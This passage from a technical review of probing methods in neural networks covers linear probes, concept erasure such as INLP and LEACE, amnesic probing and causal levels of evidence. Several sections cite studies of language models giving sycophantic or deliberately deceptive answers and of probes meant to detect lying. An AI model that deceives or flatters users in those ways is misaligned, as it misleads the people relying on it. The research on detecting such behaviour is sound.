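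The same probes also worked on later models trained from the original four. Further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03. This result is useful for anyone who wants to reuse a probe, but it does not show whether the probes detect harm or apparent harm, since a model can keep its representation of either through further training.

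### What simple classifiers explain

Garg compared several well-known probes with classifiers that had only a simple description of the input, such as the letter sequences in a name. The scores are R² for New York and accuracy for the rest.

| What the probe predicts | Simple classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places in New York | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| A chatbot user's age, gender, education or social status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
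| Othello squares: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of Spanish translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |

In Othello, players turn over each other's discs, so a disc's current colour can differ from its colour when it was placed. A simple classifier knew who placed each disc and when, but not which discs were later turned over. It still beat a linear probe that labelled discs as black or white from the activations of a network trained to predict Othello moves. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, the linear probe was almost perfect. The evidence that the network represents turned discs linearly therefore depends on the choice of labels.

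Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on number comparisons. Word and letter patterns alone were enough for 97% to 99% accuracy within the number datasets, so high probe accuracy there was little evidence that the probes read truth. The probes also worked on Spanish translations, where those patterns were useless, which is better evidence for that.

A probe and a simple classifier can perform similarly while using different cues. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-based classifier detected sycophantic answers with an AUC only 0.01 to 0.08 below that of the probes. Wording could explain most of the probes' success, but the comparison does not prove it. Even a large gap does not show that a probe reads the named concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for detecting sentiment from activations and 0.83 from counts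 of words and word pairs, which miss much of the meaning of phrases like "not bad". The activations provide information that the counts do not, but that information could still be a correlate of sentiment that word counts cannot capture.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these five kinds of statement worked well on the others, which is hard to explain by a quirk of one dataset.

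The probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. In the first kind, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. In the second, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they went against the user's expectations. A probe that reads truth should get the labels for the second kind backwards, so this definition of lying partly explains the low score. Consistent with this, a probe trained on those labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth.

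A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on held-out examples from each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, and that a failed transfer does not rule them out. They are right about failed transfer, as the film and restaurant reviews illustrate. Their claim that general directions exist is less secure, because the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind and could have added up several narrow directions, each useful for a different kind of truth.

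### When one quantity fixes another

Arithmetic makes the problem easier to study because researchers can list the related quantities in advance. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the last digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines both the answer's last digit, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe for the answer's last digit could therefore succeed on a network that represents only this product.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims that people often draw from one probe score. The researchers tested these claims on three models, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had to add or multiply two numbers below 100. Testing 108 quantities, such as digits, carries and sums, at five layers in each model gave 1,620 cases. For the later tests, the researchers pooled the results from three ways of preparing the activations and kept only the cases that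 each test could evaluate.

| Claim | Test | Cases that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | The average activations for different values vary more than they do with shuffled values | 1,445 of 1,620 (89%) |
| Shape | A named shape fits the activations better than a smooth curve | A ribbon or a torus in all 338 strongly supported comparisons |
| Ownership | The evidence for the shape grows when related quantities are removed | 253 of 1,330 (19%) |
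| Causal use | Changing the activations along the shape changes the score of the correct answer | About 42% of 1,330 |
| All four | | 46 of 1,330 (3%) |

The shapes matter because numbers often lie on curves in activation space. Last digits repeat every ten numbers, so a circle can represent them with 9 next to 0. A ribbon here is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and a torus combines two circles.

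To test ownership, the researchers used a list of related quantities that they had drawn up before the experiments. They removed the directions that encode these quantities from the activations and fitted the shape again. Let g be the log evidence for the shape minus that for a smooth curve, and g⊥ the same difference after the removal. The test is the sign of

Δ = g − g⊥

If Δ is negative, the evidence grew, and the researchers attribute the shape to the quantity itself. Otherwise, they attribute it to a related quantity, as they did in 81% of the cases.

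At layer 20 of GPT-J, one quantity that passed all four tests was the sum of the tens digits in an addition problem. For 23 + 17, this sum is 2 + 1 = 3. Removing the directions for the two tens digits raised the evidence gap from 29,580 to 55,758 nats, so the shape does not seem to come from the separate digits.

The 81% is hard to interpret because a shape counts as inherited if its evidence weakens at all, however much is left. For some quantities, the arithmetic also makes that verdict almost inevitable. When two digits are multiplied, the only products ending in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the average activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the activations for those three products. Removing the directions for the product therefore removes nearly everything that distinguishes one last digit from another. This would happen even if the network had a separate code for the last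 digit, because that code would also affect the averages for the products. All 30 verdicts on the last digit in multiplication were "inherited". Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal can take away a quantity's own directions. A shape can also be wrongly classed as owned if the list leaves out the quantity it comes from.

Ownership also did little to predict causal use, since changing the activations affected the answer about equally often for owned shapes (41%) and inherited ones (42%). All of these results come from one position, the "=" sign just before the answer, and only from problems the models solved. The 46 successes are not independent, because they come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, some of which succeeded under more than one way of preparing the activations.

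### An answer or the next word

Researchers have used probes to find when a model settles on an answer as it writes out its reasoning. Such a probe may instead read a correlate, the candidate answer that the model is about to mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the settled answer and the upcoming candidate on the same activations.

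One experiment used puzzles with several candidate answers, keeping only those that Qwen3.5-4B solved. The probes read the model's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. The probe that predicted which candidate the model would name next was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. The probe that predicted the model's final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

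The probe predicted the model's final answer accurately only around the point where the model wrote it. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before that point, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. The 86% figure alone does not show that the probe had found a decision, because it may only have read the next word.

The model may have represented an answer earlier on, despite the low scores there. When the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations, the probe could detect it at a tenth of its full strength, with 31.7% accuracy. But the model may store its own answer in a different form, which the probe could miss.

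Han and colleagues also found that the final answer was easier to read when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points and the probe for the next option mentioned by 23. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was not just reading which option was correct. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so it is unclear why the result reversed.

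### Separating a concept from its correlates

Researchers have several ways to test for a correlate, and each can rule out different things:

| Method | What success can establish | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on new datasets | The probe does not depend on quirks of its training data | Both datasets share the same correlate |
| Matched pairs | The properties held constant within each pair do not explain the score | Another property changes along with the concept |
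| Removing listed correlates and refitting | Something remains that the removed directions do not explain | The list is incomplete, or the correlate is also stored non-linearly |
| Encoding probes | The concept helps to predict the activations even when the listed correlates are included | The measured correlates are poor substitutes for the real ones |

Matched pairs are the most direct remedy when researchers know the correlate. In the review example, adding a matching number of positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews would change the difference between the means from (2, 6) to (2, 0), and the probe would read only sentiment. Ying and colleagues used matched pairs in their data on agreeing with users. The two examples in each pair have the same question and user biography, and differ only in the answer the user prefers and the answer the model gives.

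Encoding probes reverse the usual direction. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, train a linear regression to predict the activations from several properties at once. They then leave out one property, fit the regression again and measure how much the unexplained variance rises:

contribution = UV(without the property) − UV(all properties), where UV = 1 − R²

Conditional probing can also control for a correlate, but it predicts one label at a time. An encoding probe puts the contributions of all the properties on the same scale. If two properties always occur together, leaving out either one does not raise the unexplained variance, because the other explains the same variance. Leaving out both does raise it, which shows that the data cannot separate the two properties.

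To test whether BERT encodes grammar or only the identity of words that usually have a certain grammatical role, Shen and colleagues predicted its activations from static word vectors and from syntactic properties such as part of speech and depth in the parse tree. The word vectors contributed more, but leaving out the syntactic properties also increased the unexplained variance at every layer. The researchers conclude that word identity does not fully explain why syntax is decodable. That is plausible, but the word vectors were an imperfect substitute for word identity. A linear classifier could predict only 63% of the parts of speech from them, far less than word lookup usually achieves. Some of the contribution credited to syntax may therefore be information about individual words that the vectors missed.

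In wav2vec2, a speech network, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and averaged over the classes. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity did. A property can be easy to decode even if it accounts for little of the variation in the activations.

The size of a contribution also depends on how researchers describe the property. When Shen and colleagues cut the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size. Comparisons between properties are therefore less reliable than comparisons of one property across models. A property that explains a lot of the variance may still have no effect on the network's output, because an encoding probe, like an ordinary one, only measures associations.

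## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can read its intended concept accurately without showing anything about how the network produces its output. Researchers train the probe after the network has been trained, and the probe's predictions never go back into the network. Walker and colleagues proved that later layers can discard a difference that a linear probe reads perfectly.

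Some early probing studies took high probe scores as evidence that the network uses a property. Researchers have since tested this by training networks on tasks where a property is useless and checking whether a probe can still read it, and by changing the activations of trained networks to see whether the output changes.

### Properties that a network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used natural language inference, a task in which a network gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. From a dataset of 392,702 such pairs, they kept the 69,652 whose main verbs are both in the past tense. Because tense is the same in every example, it cannot help a network choose an answer. They made a similar dataset with only singular subjects and another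 with only singular objects.

For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full dataset, in which the property varies. They then trained an MLP probe to predict the property from the networks' sentence vectors, using a separate set of sentences that included both tenses or both grammatical numbers. The words that carried the property in the test sentences never occurred in the probe's training data, so the probe could not have succeeded by memorising words.

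These are the probe's accuracies for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varies | Random initial word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
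| Number of object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless hardly changed the probe's accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the networks started with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so much of the information came from the pretrained vectors. But even with random vectors, accuracy stayed above 50% and was about the same whether or not the property varied.

The experiment shows that a probe can reach about 80% accuracy on a property that never helped the network during its main training. It does not show that the comparison networks used tense, because they may not have needed it either.

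In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, although those networks did the main task just as well. Irrelevant information may therefore remain partly because a network has spare capacity.

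### Removing a probe's direction

To test a network that is already trained, researchers can remove the property from its activations and let the network finish its computation. If w is the weight vector of a linear probe, this projection removes everything the probe reads:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

Since w · h′ is always zero, the probe now gives every text the same score.

In the earlier example, the corrected direction, w = (4.5, −4.5), classified all six statements correctly. For the statement at (4, 2), w · h is 9 and ‖w‖² is 40.5. To remove the component along w, we subtract 9/40.5 × (4.5, −4.5) = (1, −1) and get (3, 3). The table gives the results for all six statements, using this method and two other ways of removing the label.

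| Original vector | Label | Corrected direction removed | Mean difference removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | true | (3, 3) | (0, 2) | (3.5, 2) |
| (6, 2) | true | (4, 4) | (0, 2) | (3.5, 2) |
| (8, 5) | true | (6.5, 6.5) | (0, 5) | (6.5, 5) |
| (1, 1) | false | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2.5, 1) |
| (3, 4) | false | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 4) | (5.5, 4) |
| (5, 4) | false | (4.5, 4.5) | (0, 4) | (5.5, 4) |
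| Average | true | (4.5, 4.5) | (0, 3) | (4.5, 3) |
| Average | false | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (4.5, 3) |

Removing the corrected direction disables the old probe, but the true statements still have a higher average than the false ones. A new probe with its threshold halfway between the averages gets four of the six statements right.

### Repeated removal

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by repeating the procedure, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, projects the vectors so that the classifier can no longer read anything from them, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It continues until no classifier does better than always giving the most common answer.

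One test of INLP used word vectors for the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. At first, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but an MLP still reached 85.0%. INLP had made the gender information hard to read linearly without removing all of it.

Each round also removes any other information the vectors store along the same directions. In the example, a second round would remove the diagonal and move all six points to (0, 0).

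### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, shows how to block linear probes without repeated training. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant answer if and only if every class has the same average vector. A linear probe's average score over a class's examples equals its score for the class's average vector. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, scores that vary around this average cannot give a lower loss than the average itself. So if the classes share an average vector, the probe does no better than giving every example the same probabilities.

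The table shows that removing the mean difference θ once is enough for two classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection blocked linear classifiers of gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

LEACE reaches the same guarantee with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors, among all methods that apply a fixed matrix and add a constant. Its general formula is

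r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors, W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the rescaled directions that vary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two classes, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − ((v · (h − μ)) / (v · θ)) θ

where v is the corrected direction. LEACE thus uses the corrected direction to decide how far to move each point, and moves it along the mean difference. In the example, the average squared change is 2.9. Removing the mean difference by ordinary projection would change the points by 4.9 on average, even if we then shifted them back to their original centre.

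The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. After LEACE, labeling a point "true" whenever its second coordinate is below 3 still gets four of the six points right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUC, noting that some linear scores can still help rank examples when the averages are equal.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT-base uses to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer's vectors and passed the results to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions harms word prediction as much, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the property.

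Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. That is so high because the words were visible in its input.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed (of 768) | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
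| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The clearest evidence that the network uses a property is for part of speech. Removing part-of-speech information, with 12 tags, lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Phrase boundaries were also easy to read, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

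Their conclusion that dependency labels also matter is less convincing. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and almost any network would fail after that. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% with either kind of removal, so by their own rule that result is not evidence that BERT uses the labels.

Probe accuracy was nearly unrelated to the drop in word prediction, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.09. But six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship, and INLP removed very different numbers of directions for each one. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since they show directly that a property can be decodable at a layer even when later computation doesn't depend on it.

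The results for individual words strengthen the case that BERT uses part of speech. With the words hidden, removing information about the 12 tags lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. Losing the part of speech would produce this pattern, but general damage to the vectors would not obviously do so.

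### Damage to other information

INLP has to remove many directions, so it can easily remove unrelated information too. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment with both methods, removing the property from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

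The two methods gave different results for where removing part of speech matters most. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Linear probes read part of speech best from earlier layers. The layer where a property is easiest to read may therefore not be the layer where removing it matters most, which is another reason not to assume that the pipeline order shows where BERT uses each property.

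However, BERT may still need part of speech in the early layers even if removing it there has little effect, because later layers can recover it from other tokens or from non-linear traces. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 after removal from the upper layers.

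To prevent this recovery, *LEACE* removed part of speech from the input to every layer of several text-generating models. It started with the first layer and fitted each removal to the activations left by the earlier removals. The table shows the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older method that also blocks linear probes but ignores correlations between activations.

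| Model | No removal | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

These results are probably evidence that the models rely on part of speech to some extent, since removing random directions had almost no effect. The researchers consider the evidence strong, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. SAL raised the loss much more than LEACE, although both methods remove the same linearly readable property. After LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than a model that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use the topic and the preceding words, so LEACE must have disrupted more than part of speech.

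Erasing a property can damage other information, which makes the property look more important than it is. It can also leave traces of the property behind, which can make it look less important. LEACE reduces the first problem but not the second, because it blocks only linear probes and a network's later layers are not linear. Methods designed to block one kind of non-linear classifier have tended to leave the information readable by another kind. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without harming other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

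### Deleting one direction is not a test of necessity

*Refit the Probe* shows that deleting only the probe's own direction doesn't establish whether the network needs the property, because the property is usually still there afterward. Many studies rely on this deletion, concluding that the network needs the property if the output gets worse and can do without it if the output doesn't.

Suppose a layer stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can read y just as well from the second coordinate. If the network uses the first coordinate, the deletion ruins its output even though y is still available. The deletion leaves the output unchanged if the network uses the second coordinate, even though the output depends entirely on y.

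The study tested small networks on three tasks: tracking the depth of nested brackets, tracking whether a running count is odd or even, and combining a series of rearrangements of three objects. Five network designs, three tasks and four random seeds gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, a new probe's accuracy after the deletion was within 2 percentage points of the original. On the bracket task, a transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, while a new probe read the depth as well as before.

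The study then used INLP to remove many directions and, for comparison, removed equally many random ones. On the odd-or-even and rearrangement tasks, deleting one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, INLP reduced it by 78% to 98%, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The networks evidently depended on the directions that carried the property, although deleting a single direction had suggested otherwise.

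This is a clear reversal, but INLP removed a large part of each layer. In 12 of the 15 combinations of network and task, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 of the 128 directions before a new probe fell to chance. On the bracket task, removing that many random directions was itself destructive, so removing 32 gives a fairer comparison. With 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy when INLP chose them and 4% when they were random.

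LEACE would be a useful check on these results. In the (y, y) example, one projection along the mean difference removes both copies, so blocking linear probes on the odd-or-even task should not require removing dozens of directions.

Removing everything a linear probe can read does not always impair a network's performance. In one run, INLP removed 23 directions from a Mamba model, which reads its input in order and updates a memory. A new probe on the odd-or-even task was then 51.4% accurate, essentially chance, but the model still solved the task. It may have used a non-linear trace of the count or worked it out from information elsewhere.

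The study recommends training a new probe after every deletion, before drawing any conclusion from the output. This takes little compute and catches the most basic failure, a deletion that did not remove the property.

### Features that the probe and the network share

A probe's direction can affect the output even if most of the components it weights heavily do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. Projecting out the probe's whole direction switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" for 18.1% of statements.

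To find out which parts of the direction mattered, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. They ranked the 16,384 features in this set twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in it. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

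The researchers then subtracted features from the activations. On average over five runs, removing 23 features that were on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing 23 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. In another comparison, the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did.

The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answers, but less than the shared features. Some difference was expected, because the researchers had selected the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output. That selection cannot fully explain the difference, though, because in a test with 16 features per group, features chosen only for the model's sensitivity to them changed 5.4% of the answers, while the shared features changed 12.1%.

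Part of the problem was ranking features by how closely they align with the probe's direction, because a closely aligned feature may hardly ever be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, 16 features chosen from the probe alone changed 17.6% of the answers, almost as many as the whole direction. The probe contained good information about what influences the model, but its weights alone were a poor guide to it.

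In a test with 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features influence the answer, but removing them did not make the model honest. The study covers one layer of one model.

Other interventions also give mixed results. In the arithmetic study by Kumar and colleagues, changing the activations affected the answer less than half the time.

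### Syntax that does not reach the answer

A model can also fail at a task even when a probe can read the correct answer from its activations. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested this with pairs such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised".

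They used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each kind. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-14B when it had to choose the correct paraphrase:

| Sentence type | Model's answers | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Like "told" | 95.8% | 100% |
| Like "promised" | 58.3% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes who leaves but often relies on the nearest noun when it answers. The 100% may overstate how well the probe works, because it is the best score over many layers and combinations of tokens, with only 24 sentences of each type. A probe could also succeed by recognising the verb, since "promised" alone shows that the subject is the one who leaves. To test for this, the researchers excluded all sentences with a given verb from the probe's training data. The probe still worked on the 14-billion-weight model, but on the six smaller models its success on sentences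 with verbs like "promised" depended on recognising the verb. Only the largest model therefore provides clear evidence that a probe can decode syntax that the model's answers often don't reflect.

The study also found that, in instruction-tuned models, copying in activations from another run corrected the answer most effectively about ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no effect. The researchers think the information has to reach a later layer before the model can use it to answer. Alternatively, the probe may read a form of the information that never affects the answer.

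### Which claim needs which evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks by the kind of evidence they need. They use three levels from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of causation. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, where h is the representation at some layer and y records whether the model refuses:

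| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations predict refusal: p(y given h) differs from p(y) | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Setting h to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
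| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model answered, a specific change to h would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change would work for other prompts |

Probe accuracy belongs to the first level, no matter how high it is or how carefully researchers choose the baselines. Selectivity and codelength belong there too, because neither changes the network's activations. Amnesic probing, which does change them, belongs to the second level.

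If adding a direction makes a model refuse, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal under those conditions, but the model may normally refuse for other reasons. Showing that the model needs the direction to refuse requires removing it, and the removal may be incomplete or damage other information.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot survey and found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supports. They judged this largely by the verbs, and counted words such as "encodes" as possible claims of the strongest kind. Many probing researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the property, so the survey is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false conclusions.

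The third level is also easier to reach for networks than for most things scientists study. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to the activations and compare the outputs, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. It is harder to know what information the change removed. If a projection removes part-of-speech information along with a lot of other information about the sentence, the comparison shows the effect of the whole projection, but not what the model would have done without the part-of-speech information alone.
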